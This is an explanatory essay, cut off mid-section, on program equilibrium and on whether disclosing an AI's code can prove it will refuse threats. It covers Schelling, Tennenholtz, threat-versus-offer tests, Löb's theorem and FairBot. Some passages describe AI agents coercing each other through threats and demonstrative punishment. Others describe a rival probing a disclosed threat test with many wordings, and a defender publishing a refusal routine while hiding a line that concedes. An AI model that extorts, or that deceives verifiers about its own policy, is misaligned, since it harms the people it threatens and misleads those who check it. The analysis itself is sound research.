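# Program equilibrium and source-code disclosure as proof that an AI will not concede to threats

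## The threat, the policy of refusing, and why the rival must believe it

Program equilibrium is an idea in game theory for players that act through computer programs. Each player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code and then chooses the player's action. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004, and researchers now call the wider field open-source game theory. Most of their work is about how two programs that can read each other might cooperate. But readable code also matters for extortion, because an extorter has much less reason to make a threat if it can read in advance that its victim will not give in.

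Suppose one AI system, the defender, protects a group of people, and another, the rival, may threaten to harm them unless it gets something it wants. The defender has a refusal policy, a rule under which it does not concede to threats even when refusing leads to a worse outcome than conceding. If the defender refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the policy has made things worse. The policy is valuable only because it can deter threats, and it deters them only if the rival believes beforehand that the defender will refuse. One way to convince the rival would be to give it the defender's decision procedure (the code or model weights that determine what the defender will do) to check.

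### An example with numbers

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the website s-risks.org, has a simple case that adapts well. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. By pressing a button Alice can wipe out everything Bob has, though doing so costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 for leaving it alone. Put the rival in Alice's place and the defender in Bob's. The rival demands 1,000, and it can destroy 10,000 worth of what the defender protects, at a cost of 500 to itself. Measured from a starting point where nobody threatens anybody, the payoffs are:

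| What happens | Rival | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| The rival makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| The defender concedes | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| The defender refuses and the rival carries out the threat | −500 | −10,000 |
| The defender refuses and the rival backs down | 0 | 0 |

These numbers suit the rival. A companion essay, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, proposes some rules of thumb for when extortion works well. The extorter should stand to gain more than it risks, and here it could win 1,000 against a loss of 500. Paying should cost the victim less than the further loss from holding out, and here that is 1,000 against 9,000. The threat should also hurt the victim more than the extorter, which it does twenty times over. (I would lean least on that last ratio if the two sides did not count in the same currency, since one agent's utility divided by another's has no fixed meaning.)

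Suppose the rival has made its threat and the defender has refused. The rival would lose 500 and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, and would lose nothing by backing down. A rival that does whatever is best for it at each moment therefore backs down, a defender that understands this refuses, and a rival that foresees the refusal has no reason to make the threat. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, spoke of the built-in implausibility of threats, since carrying them out is damaging to the threatener, even irrational. He lists a few ways for an extorter to get around this problem. The first is to bind itself irrevocably, and others include putting up a forfeit that it loses by backing down and appearing irrational.

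Binding oneself in this way is a commitment, a step that leaves one unable or unwilling to change course later. A threat or policy is credible to the extent that the other side expects whoever made it to follow through.

Commitment changes the outcome. If the rival has bound itself to destroy the 10,000 after any refusal, the defender concedes, because conceding loses it 1,000 and refusing loses it 10,000. If the defender has bound itself first to refuse, and the rival knows it, the rival makes no threat, because a binding threat would bring it −500 and no threat brings it 0. Each side would therefore like to be the one that is committed. If both commit without knowing about the other, the rival gets −500 and the defender gets −10,000, which is the worst outcome for both.

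If the rival's choice is fixed, the defender never gains by refusing. Refusing and conceding do equally well if the rival makes no threat, and refusing loses 9,000 more if the rival makes a binding one. Game theorists say that conceding weakly dominates refusing. A refusal policy can therefore help the defender only by changing what the rival chooses, and against binding threats, a policy that the rival has not heard of or does not believe only increases the defender's losses.

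### Binding oneself, and doing it in time

*An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), explained how a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In his example, a buyer would like to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows what it is worth to him, so she doesn't believe him when he says he will go no higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more in total than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

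If the seller doesn't know about the bet, the buyer has given up flexibility and gained nothing. Even if the seller does know, he can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. An AI system has much the same weakness if its developers can rewrite its policy during a crisis, because the rival can make its demand to the developers instead.

Schelling's essay is mostly about people who make demands, but he also gave examples of people who protect themselves against demands. A traffic officer who writes the licence number on a numbered ticket before he speaks to the driver can no longer give in, because he cannot erase the ticket. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and locks. The sign works because a robber reads it before deciding whether to rob the truck.

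According to Schelling, a defender must show that it is obstinate before the other side commits itself to a threat. If the defender's stubbornness becomes known only after the threat is binding, both sides lose. He illustrated the danger with bargaining by post. A letter binds its writer on signature but reaches the other party days later, so each may sign a final offer while the other's is still in the mail, and then there is no sale. Similarly, if a defender commits itself on Monday but doesn't tell the rival until Wednesday, the rival can commit itself to the threat in between.

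Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of making commitments. Ransom policy illustrates the problem. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransom for abducted citizens, but only the United States and Britain kept it. A kidnapper who looked only at the signatures could not have told which governments would refuse to pay.

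### How much belief is enough

The rival does not have to be certain that the defender will refuse. Let *q* be its credence in a refusal, i.e. the probability it gives to one. If it commits itself to the threat, it expects to gain 1,000 with probability 1 − *q* and to lose 500 with probability *q*. Threatening beats doing nothing only if

1000(1 − *q*) − 500*q* > 0,

which comes to *q* < 2/3. Above two thirds, a rival that cares only about these payoffs makes no threat.

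More generally, if the rival stands to gain *G* from a concession and to lose *L* by carrying out the threat, the threshold is *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the rival would lose 5,000 by pressing the button, a credence of one sixth in a refusal would be enough. If it would lose only 50, it would have to be more than 95% sure. A larger demand also raises the threshold, so a defender with more to hand over needs a more believable refusal. If the demand were 5,000 instead of 1,000 and the rival would still lose 500, the threshold would be about 91%.

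The two-thirds threshold is lower if the defender can hit back. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob a second button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is sure to press it after Alice presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500, and a credence of about 29% that he will refuse is enough to deter her. Reputation can raise the threshold, because an extorter that carries out a threat may look ruthless, which makes its later threats more credible. If the rival values that reputation at more than the 500 it loses by carrying out the threat, even certainty that the defender will refuse won't deter it. The two-thirds figure, and any conclusion drawn from it, therefore assumes that carrying out the threat is a net loss to the rival.

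A defender that would secretly concede has just as much reason to announce that it will refuse as one that really would. Suppose the rival initially has a credence of 20% that the defender would refuse. It then sees evidence that a defender that really refuses can always produce, and that a pretender can produce with probability *f*. By Bayes' rule, its credence rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8*f*), which exceeds the two-thirds threshold only if *f* is below one in eight. Anyone can make an announcement, so for announcements *f* is close to 1 and the credence stays near 20%. Source code would be better evidence only insofar as it is hard to fake.

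The defender loses 1,000 if the rival expects it to pay, and 10,000 each time it refuses a binding threat. Refusing is therefore the better policy only if it keeps the chance of a binding threat below one in ten. That limit is a little too strict, because paying tends to invite further extortion. If one payment attracted two more demands of the same size, the defender would lose 3,000 by paying and could tolerate a chance of three in ten. Still, a refusal policy that the rival only half believes could easily do more harm than paying.

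If rivals predicted perfectly, the harm would never happen. *Research priorities for preventing threats*, also on s-risks.org, explains why in a footnote. An extorter that foresees a concession gets it without having to do anything, and one that foresees a refusal makes no threat. In the example, then, the loss of 10,000 comes from rivals that guess wrong, commit themselves first, or choose not to look.

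### What each side knows about the other

The argument so far has depended only on the rival's own credence, but what the defender knows about that credence can also matter. Philosophers separate these levels with a standard distinction between mutual and common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, though each student may think that she is the only one who knows. It becomes common knowledge when one student says it aloud to the class, because everyone then knows that everyone knows, everyone knows that too, and so on without end.

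At first, the defender may be the only one who knows that it will refuse. The rival has at most a private belief that it will, say with 40% credence, which is too low to deter it. Suppose the rival then steals a copy of the defender's code and works out that the defender will refuse. The refusal is now mutual knowledge and the rival is deterred, but the defender does not know this. If the defender finds the theft in its logs, it knows that the rival knows, while the rival may still think the theft went unnoticed. The refusal becomes common knowledge only if the two go through the code openly together.

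By the two-thirds calculation, the theft alone is enough. The further levels matter when the rival can profit from seeming ignorant. Schelling pointed out that a party known to be unreachable by messages has an advantage, because the other side cannot deter it and has to restrain itself instead. A rival that has secretly read the code could pretend to be such a party, make its threat, and hope that the defender makes an exception for those who could not have known the policy. This trick gains the rival nothing if the policy has no exceptions and the rival is sure of that. If the defender discloses the code openly, the rival can no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

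Disclosure does not help if the other side cannot understand what it receives. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a waiter who has spilled gravy on a guest tells her it was his fault. His words create shared knowledge only because he can count on her to understand them. If a defender sends several hundred billion numerical weights to a rival that cannot interpret them, the rival learns only that the defender sent them.

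### Programs that read programs

One program reads another by receiving its source code as a string of text. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, start with a program they call CooperateBot, which takes its opponent's code as input, ignores it and returns "cooperate". Other programs might compare the code with their own, look for a mathematical proof of what it will do, or run it to find out. The outcome of a game is the pair of actions the programs return when each is given the other's code. The programs' designers play a game of their own when they decide which program to send.

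Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, define this game of designers, the program game, for two players. Take an ordinary game in which player *i* receives the payoff *u*ᵢ from the pair of actions that the players choose. Let run(π‖π′) stand for the action that program π returns when it receives program π′ as input; every program has to stop and return something. If the players submit π₁ and π₂, player *i* receives

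*u*ᵢ(run(π₁‖π₂), run(π₂‖π₁)).

A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player can gain by switching programs while the other player's program stays the same. Tennenholtz proved that such equilibria can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minimax value, which is the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to when it responds as well as possible. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) restates this result.

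People cannot play this game in person because they cannot hand over a readable copy of their intentions. Schelling's bets and public pledges are substitutes for such a copy. An AI agent's source code, however, determines what the agent does. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) explains that others can therefore sometimes predict the agent by reasoning about its code or running a copy in simulation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that a computer can in principle log every internal state of an AI system as it runs, whereas classical game theory assumes that players have private thoughts. According to Hadfield and Koh (2025) in *An Economy of AI Agents*, agents that condition their play on each other's source code have ways to commit that humans lack.

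Disclosing an AI's source code may not prove how it will respond to a threat. Hadfield and Koh stress that the workings of today's neural networks are still largely mysterious, so a complete copy of one does not explain how it works. An agent may also use randomness that no simulator can predict. Full access is rare, too. Duclaux and colleagues note that in most practical settings one side can do little more than query the other's model, or perhaps knows only which model family it belongs to.

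The rival may also not want to read the AI's program. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which only one player can read the other's program, and has an amount deducted from its payoff for doing so. Reading the program in effect lets the other side commit, so an extorter might well choose not to read it.

The program game also assumes away much of what makes disclosure difficult. In the game, the program a player submits is the program that acts, and both programs are submitted before anyone moves. A defender that publishes its code has neither guarantee. It has to show the rival what the program does under threat, and its own developers may not be sure. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about how countries could make credible promises on their use of powerful AI, warns that training a model on human feedback sometimes fails to produce the intended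 behaviour. The defender also has to show that the published program will be the one running when the threat arrives, rather than a second version that concedes. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, ways for countries to prove such things to each other about their AI systems still depend on unsolved technical problems. The rival also has to learn all this before it commits itself. If it finds out a day later, both commitments stand, and the people under the defender's protection lose the 10,000.

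## Writing the refusal as a program, and what readable code can sustain

A program that refuses threats needs a way to recognise them. Extorters will send the defender messages about what will happen if it doesn't do something, but so will trading partners, neighbours who have noticed a danger, and perhaps parties the defender has harmed. If the program treats all of these messages as threats, nobody can do business with the defender, but if it recognises only the crudest demands, the rival can get its 1,000 by wording the demand more carefully.

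### Telling a threat from an offer

Payoffs alone don't distinguish threats from offers. In the running example, the rival wants 1,000, and both sides end up worse off if the defender refuses and the rival carries out the threat. A buyer and a seller also end up worse off if they can't agree on a price. *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes the two cases using a "default option", roughly what an agent would have done if it were just maximising its own utility. Trade leaves both agents better off than the default. In extortion, one agent threatens to leave the other worse off than the default unless it hands over some resource, and the extorter usually gains nothing from carrying out the threat. Retaliation also hurts both sides, but an agent retaliates only after the other has done something harmful or uncooperative.

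The same demand can be a threat or an offer, depending on the default. Suppose the rival has for years pumped free water to the people the defender protects, at a cost to itself of 500 a year, and now wants 1,000 to continue. A rival that cared only about itself would stop pumping, so by the definition above this is an offer of trade. If the default is instead the normal course of events, the people would keep getting water, so the demand is a threat.

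The normal course of events also has problems as a default. An ethics handout, *Coercion* (2026), gives the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they were, but is only making them a poorer offer. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* uses "do nothing" as the default, and counts another agent's decision as blackmail if it leaves you with two options that are both worse than doing nothing. This deals with the merchant but not the pump, because "doing nothing" could mean leaving it running or no longer looking after it.

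*Factors of extortion scenarios* discusses an unclear case, laws that punish people who fail to help in an emergency. If a pure egoist would walk past by default, such a law is technically extortion, because it threatens people with something worse than the default unless they give up their time. But the average person is better off with the law, and it could also be called a kind of trade. A defender that applied the definition literally would refuse to help flood victims outside its own group if there were a penalty for not helping.

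For a refusal policy, a useful default is what the rival would do if it had been certain from the start that the defender would never give in. A refusal policy that works puts the rival in exactly this position, so the comparison shows whether the defender gains from being known to refuse. The rival then makes a threat if it says or shows that it will do some harm unless the defender meets a demand, if that harm would leave the defender worse off than the default, and if the defender would not itself be harming the rival by turning the demand down. Here is how the test sorts four messages:

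| The rival's message | What the rival would do if it were sure of a refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 1,000 or I will destroy what you protect | Nothing | Threat |
| Pay 1,000 and I will repair your dam | Nothing | Offer, because refusing leaves the defender at the default |
| I am going to flood this valley for a reservoir, so move your people | Flood the valley | Warning |
| If you attack my servers again, I will disable yours | Disable them if the defender attacks | Retaliation |

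The condition about harming the rival matters because retaliation otherwise looks just like a threat. That resemblance also makes "uncooperative" a risky word to put in the program. An extorter could call any refusal uncooperative and describe destroying the 10,000 as retaliation. But a defender that ignored all retaliation could attack others undeterred, and its neighbours would have good reason to fear it.

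Even with a precise default, the defender may not know the facts the test depends on. Suppose the rival wants 1,000 for not flooding the valley, and the flood would cost the defender 10,000. If the reservoir would earn the rival 300, the rival would build it anyway, and the defender does well to pay. If the reservoir would lose the rival 500, the demand is extortion. The rival may be the only one who knows which is true. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* notes that earlier work on program equilibrium assumed complete information, where the players know each other's payoffs, and neglected private information of this kind.

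The rival can also change the facts. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, an essay on how hard it is to tell the two apart, describes a photographer who sells compromising pictures back to the couple in them. He may have caught the couple by accident, or he may hang around places where such couples meet. Perhaps he doesn't even do that on purpose, and only photographers who happen to frequent those places make enough money to stay in the job. Likewise, a rival could take up projects that are slightly profitable and very harmful, then charge the defender for dropping them. Each demand would pass the test as an offer.

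### Tests that are too narrow or too wide

A simple test for threats might look for a stated condition, such as "if you don't pay, I will". *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which evaluates how AI agents persuade, deceive and coerce one another, suggests that this test would miss many cases of coercion. The attacking agents stated a conditional threat in only 54% of the coercion transcripts, and in 65% they used demonstrative punishment, where the attacker makes its point by punishing the target. For example, the test could miss a rival that burns down a warehouse without saying anything, waits, and then mentions that it needs 1,000.

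*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) has a more careful written test, which its researchers used to label messages between bargaining agents. A message counts as a threat if the agent signals that it will make its opponent's bargaining situation worse unless the opponent changes course. An aggressive tone is not enough, and neither is describing a consequence that the bargaining mechanism imposes. Mentioning what happens if talks fail counts only if the agent uses it as leverage. This test excludes most warnings. But "lower your claim, or we will raise ours further" counts as a threat, and a defender that refused everything of that sort could hardly bargain at all.

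Philosophers' accounts of coercion can be too broad as well. *Notes to Coercion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an account under which it would be coercive for Smith to offer to give up watching television for a fee if Jones strongly disapproves of the habit. A defender that used this test to decide which offers to refuse would never pay anyone to stop doing something it disliked, even when both would gain. According to the same notes, Alan Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that the choice between them depends on what is at issue. A judge can choose a baseline case by case, but a programmer has to write the choice into the code.

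A defender whose test for threats is too broad loses trades and may ignore warnings, while one whose test is too narrow gives in to extorters. Disclosure makes narrow tests worse, because the rival can read the test and look for a demand that gets past it. It could try thousands of wordings on its own copy before sending one.

### Three ways to write the response

The simplest program refuses every threat it recognises. Its response doesn't depend on who is threatening, how large the threat is or what the rival's code looks like, so a reader has little to check and the rival has no exception to exploit. But it also refuses when the rival has already bound itself to carry out the threat, and the defender is then certain to lose 10,000.

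The program could instead make exceptions for particular programs. It would compare the other program's text with a list and refuse unless it found a match. The list might contain the programs of parties that have settled with the defender.

A more flexible program would respond to what the other program is going to do, for example by conceding if the rival will carry out its threat and refusing if the rival is bluffing. But a rival that reads this program has a reason to commit itself to carrying out the threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), which tests ways to divert threats towards goals that matter less, includes a prompt of this kind as a default for its experiments. The prompt tells a language model to ignore threats that don't harm the user, such as a protester's threat to stop watering his own houseplants, but to give in if ignoring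 the threat could bring overwhelming harm and the threat is likely enough to be real. Disclosing this prompt would give a rival a reason to make its threats large and credible.

Rules that respond to the other side's action can also be circular. Suppose the defender concedes if and only if the rival will bind itself to the threat, and the rival binds itself if and only if the defender will concede. Both rules are satisfied if the rival binds itself and the defender concedes, but also if the rival makes no threat and the defender would refuse one, so the rules don't determine which happens. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) gives a similar example of two people who will each go on holiday if the other goes. If one of them instead wants to do the opposite of the other, while the other still wants to do the same as the first, no outcome fits.

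Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, have an example with two retailers who both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. Their solution is to let each commitment respond to the other commitment itself, and not to the action that comes out of it. In the shops' case, each advertisement would have to name a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might print. A program that compares texts does the same thing, because the other program's text is there to be read before anyone has acted. (Programs that prove facts about each other or simulate each other can respond to behaviour, but they need some way to avoid the circle.)

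### Tennenholtz's program and his theorem

The standard example of text comparison is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, so in an ordinary one-off game both defect and get 1 each.

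Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, has both players submit this program:

```
if my program = the other player's program, cooperate
otherwise, defect
```

The programs are identical, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, even a program that differs by one character, the texts don't match and the other program defects. The player who switched then gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

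Tennenholtz's definition covers any number of players. It uses each player's expected payoff because a program may return probabilities, such as "cooperate with probability 0.7", instead of a definite action. The programs in his language have no loops, so they always stop.

Others had found the basic construction earlier. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) credits McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and also names Tennenholtz and Ariel Rubinstein, who wrote about it in 1998. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), Howard called his program MIRROR. He noted just before printing that R. P. McAfee had independently reached the same result in an unpublished article.

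Howard also showed how a program can recognise its own text without a built-in command for it. The program consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. Only the instructions are copied, so the program doesn't have to contain a full copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on. The instructions check that the first part of the other program's text matches the quoted passage, and that the rest is the quoted passage inside quotation marks. A text that passes both checks is an exact copy. Howard's version in BASIC has 18 lines of instructions, 18 lines that store a copy of them, and a line that ends the program.

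Tennenholtz's theorem about minimax values extends this to other games. In symbols, player *i*'s minimax value is

*v*ᵢ = min max *u*ᵢ,

where the minimum is over the other players' strategies and the maximum is over player *i*'s replies. Program equilibria can sustain any feasible payoffs in which every player *i* gets *v*ᵢ or more.

The proof extends the program for the Prisoner's Dilemma. To sustain a chosen outcome, all players submit the same text, which contains each player's part in that outcome and, for each player, the strategies by which the others can hold it to its minimax value. When the program runs, it looks up which player it is acting for and compares its own text with the others'. If all the texts match, it plays its part in the chosen outcome. If player *i*'s text is different, it plays its part in holding player *i* to its minimax value, *v*ᵢ. A player who switches programs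 therefore gets at most *v*ᵢ, and the chosen outcome gives it at least that much.

Economists call results of this sort folk theorems. The best-known ones are about repeated games, in which players punish a cheat in later rounds. A program game has only one round, but the programs can still punish a cheat in it, because each one reads the others' code and can detect a change before it acts.

Tennenholtz's version doesn't let the players toss a coin together, because each program draws its random numbers separately. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a game in which two players each fight or give way. If both fight, each can expect 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. Each could expect 5 if a shared coin toss decided who gives way, but the best equal result with separate random choices is 3⅛ each.

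Kalai and colleagues close the gap with a lottery that both players control. Each picks a number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum decides the outcome. If one player picks at random, the other can't influence the result. They use this lottery to prove a folk theorem for every finite two-player game, including payoffs that need a shared lottery, and each player can still play without committing.

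### What the theorem allows in the threat game

In the running example, suppose the rival chooses between a binding threat and no threat, and the defender chooses between conceding and refusing. This version leaves out bluffs, so a refused threat always leads to the harm. The rival's minimax value is 0, because if the defender refuses, the rival gets 0 without a threat and −500 with one. The defender's minimax value is −1,000, because if the rival makes the threat, the defender loses 1,000 by conceding and 10,000 by refusing.

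If the rival makes no threat and the defender would refuse one, both get 0. Each side gets at least its minimax value, so a program equilibrium can sustain this outcome. If the rival makes the threat and the defender concedes, the rival gets 1,000 and the defender gets −1,000. Each side still gets at least its minimax value, so another program equilibrium sustains extortion.

Neither outcome requires programs that read each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if neither player gains by switching alone from a pair of definite actions, that pair remains an equilibrium when each player submits a program that ignores its input and takes that player's action. Two such pairs are "never threaten" with "always refuse" and "always threaten" with "always concede".

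With programs that do read, everything in between becomes possible too. Suppose both sides submit this text, with *t* as some fixed probability:

```
if I act for the rival:
    if the defender's text = mine, threaten with probability t
    otherwise, threaten
if I act for the defender:
    if the rival's text = mine, concede to any threat
    otherwise, refuse
```

The rival expects 1,000*t* and the defender expects −1,000*t*. With *t* = 0.3, the rival gains 300 on average and the defender loses 300. If the defender switched to another program, it would certainly be threatened and would get at most −1,000. If the rival switched, the defender would refuse and the rival would get at most 0. Neither has a reason to switch, whatever *t* is.

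Some equilibria are worse for both sides. The two could settle on programs in which the rival threatens with probability 0.1 and the defender concedes to half of all threats. The rival would expect 25 and the defender −550, which is within both limits, and the rival would have a 5% chance of destroying the 10,000. Program equilibria in this example can sustain a chance of destruction of up to about 9.5%. The joint lottery of Kalai and colleagues adds no new outcomes here, since separate random choices already reach every possible mixture. The theorem rules out only a bigger chance of destruction, or a result that one side could improve on by ignoring the other's program.

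Reading does change the defender's incentives, because the rival's choice can now depend on the defender's text. If the rival's program threatens every defender except one that always refuses, a defender that always refuses gets 0 and a defender with any other program gets at most −1,000, so always refusing is strictly better. The rival can't get more than 0 from a defender that always refuses, so these two programs are also in equilibrium.

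But reading can benefit the rival in the same way. Suppose the defender's program concedes to a rival that always threatens and refuses every other rival. Against this defender, the rival gets 1,000 by always threatening and at most 0 with any other program. The defender can't improve on its program either, because it would lose 10,000 by refusing a rival that always threatens.

Readable code makes it possible to sustain refusal, but it doesn't determine whether the outcome is refusal or successful extortion. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reaches a similar view about two agents who can simulate each other perfectly. It considers two outcomes equally plausible. The victim may refuse, and the extorter, foreseeing this, gives up. Or the extorter may verifiably commit itself, and the victim, foreseeing this, gives in. The essay leaves open which of the two agents gains from visible source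 code.

In many other program games, the players could settle on an equilibrium by talking. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem with an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts. A sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same contract, and they can easily agree on one beforehand because both want the sale. A rival and a defender have much less to agree on. Both want to avoid the rival destroying the 10,000, but if the outcome is extortion rather than refusal, the defender loses whatever the rival gains.

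The experiments of Duclaux and colleagues give some reason for hope about selection, but they use the Prisoner's Dilemma. When programs could learn more about each other, cooperation did better in a simulation where successful programs spread. Mutual cooperation is better for both players than mutual defection, so programs that cooperate with each other do well. For example, Howard imagines a tournament in which five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect all play each other once. Each MIRROR program scores 13 points, and each defector scores 9. The threat game has no such outcome for both sides to move towards, because a successful extorter prefers extortion to peace.

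If each side submits the program that suits it best, the result may not be an equilibrium. "Always threaten" against "always refuse" gives −500 and −10,000. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, says in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that credible commitments can help AI systems cooperate but could also let several parties lock in incompatible demands.

### Why text matching is brittle

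Tennenholtz's proof requires the players to submit exactly the same text. Suppose the rival and defender agree on a text under which the rival threatens only if their texts don't match, and the defender refuses any threat. An engineer on the defender's side then corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, a note for human readers that doesn't affect what the program does. The defender would still refuse any threat, but the rival's program finds a mismatch and makes one. The defender refuses, and the rival destroys the 10,000.

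Howard saw that anyone could copy his program, insert extra spaces and adjust the stored copy to fit, and the new version would recognise itself but not the original. This would create groups of programs that cooperate among themselves but defect against others that are almost identical. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two such programs, one in C++ and one in Python, that defect against each other. AI systems that get regular updates would rarely match exactly for long.

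A defender that always refuses doesn't have this weakness itself, because it never reads the rival's code. But it still depends on how the rival reads its code. If the rival's program spares only one exact version of the defender, every update to the defender puts it at risk until the rival updates its program too.

Looser matching would help but would reduce security somewhat. Howard suggested comparing only the part of the program that handles the game, so that everything else could differ. He also noted that two different programs could be written to recognise each other, which would suit a defender and a rival with different jobs. Nakayama's *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* proved that a program can recognise similar programs as well as exact copies, so that a wider group can cooperate.

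With a threat, however, a small difference in code can determine whether the defender concedes. A defender could disclose a refusal routine that matches perfectly and add a line elsewhere that skips it when the threatened loss is above 5,000. Howard compared his program with what biologists call the green-beard effect, in which a gene gives its carriers a visible label and makes them help others with the same label. Mutants that have the label but don't help can exploit this. An exact text match prevents such exploitation because the label is the whole program, but a partial match can accept some programs that share the label and behave differently.

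Ideally, the rival would accept any program that refuses threats and reject any that doesn't, however it is written. No general procedure can tell the two apart for every possible program, but a rival can check many particular programs by proving what they will do or by running them.

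## Letting the rival prove what the program will do

A rival that has the defender's source code can try to prove that the defender's program refuses when the rival threatens. The programs can also look for proofs themselves, so that one might cooperate if it can prove that the other will cooperate. This rule depends only on what the other program does, so it is less brittle than comparing the programs' texts.

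The proofs have to be in a formal system, a fixed list of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check every step. Most of this research uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode any text, so PA can express statements about programs and about its own proofs. Logicians write □φ (read "box φ") for the statement that φ is provable in PA. The results below assume that PA is sound, i.e. that everything it proves is true.

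Critch and colleagues use the simplest kind of proof search. It goes through strings in alphabetical order, checks whether each is a valid proof of the statement, and stops when it finds one or reaches a limit on length. The theory is easier without the limit, but a search that finds nothing would then never end. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an online explanation of the subject, avoids this problem by giving the programs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a computation will ever stop. No real computer could run such programs, but most of what they do carries over to programs that real computers can run.

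### Löb's theorem

Anyone who trusts PA will accept that if PA proves a statement, the statement is true. One might expect PA to prove this about itself, so that □φ → φ would be a theorem for every φ. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it is a theorem only when PA also proves φ outright:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

When φ is "0 = 1", PA can disprove φ, so proving □φ → φ would amount to proving that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, in other words that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA would then also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove that it is. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) treats it as a special case of Löb's theorem.

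Critch and colleagues sketch the usual proof of Löb's theorem, which uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, then φ." The proof assumes that PA proves □φ → φ, then takes four steps, all within PA.

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. PA can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Together with Ψ itself, this gives a proof of φ. So □Ψ → □φ.
2. By assumption □φ → φ, so □Ψ → φ.
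3. But "if Ψ has a proof, then φ" is just what Ψ means. PA has therefore proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ now has a proof, step 2 gives φ.

Löb's theorem is about self-fulfilling statements, which become true if someone proves them. Critch and colleagues mention a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the recipient believes in it. Smullyan uses the theorem to argue that the cure is bound to work.

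### FairBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot:

```
if PA proves that the other program cooperates with me, cooperate
otherwise, defect
```

FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program will too, so no program can exploit it. But it is hard to see what two FairBots would do against each other, because each seems to need a proof about the other's proof, and so on forever. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen if the proofs had a length limit. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% guessed that the programs would reach the limit without finding a proof and defect.

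In fact they cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. Suppose two people have written FairBot in different ways. Let P be "the first FairBot cooperates" and Q be "the second FairBot cooperates". The proof has five lines:

| PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|
| □P → Q, and □Q → P | The code of the two programs |
| (□P and □Q) → (P and Q) | The line above |
| □(P and Q) → (□P and □Q) | A proof of both statements gives a proof of each |
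| □(P and Q) → (P and Q) | The two lines above, put together |
| P and Q | Löb's theorem |

The first line describes the code, which makes each FairBot cooperate if there is a proof that the other does. The next two lines are simple logic. The fourth line states that a proof of mutual cooperation would make both programs cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists. Each FairBot finds it when it searches, so both cooperate.

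One can't prove mutual defection in the same way. FairBot defects because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, not because it has found a proof of defection.

FairBots cooperate even when their source code is written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues show that they can also use different formal systems, as long as both systems can prove the steps used in the argument.

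### PrudentBot and its second check

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. That earns it 2, although it could safely defect and earn 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also looks at how the other program treats DefectBot, a program that always defects:

```
if PA proves that the other program cooperates with me,
and PA+1 proves that it defects against DefectBot, cooperate
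otherwise, defect
```

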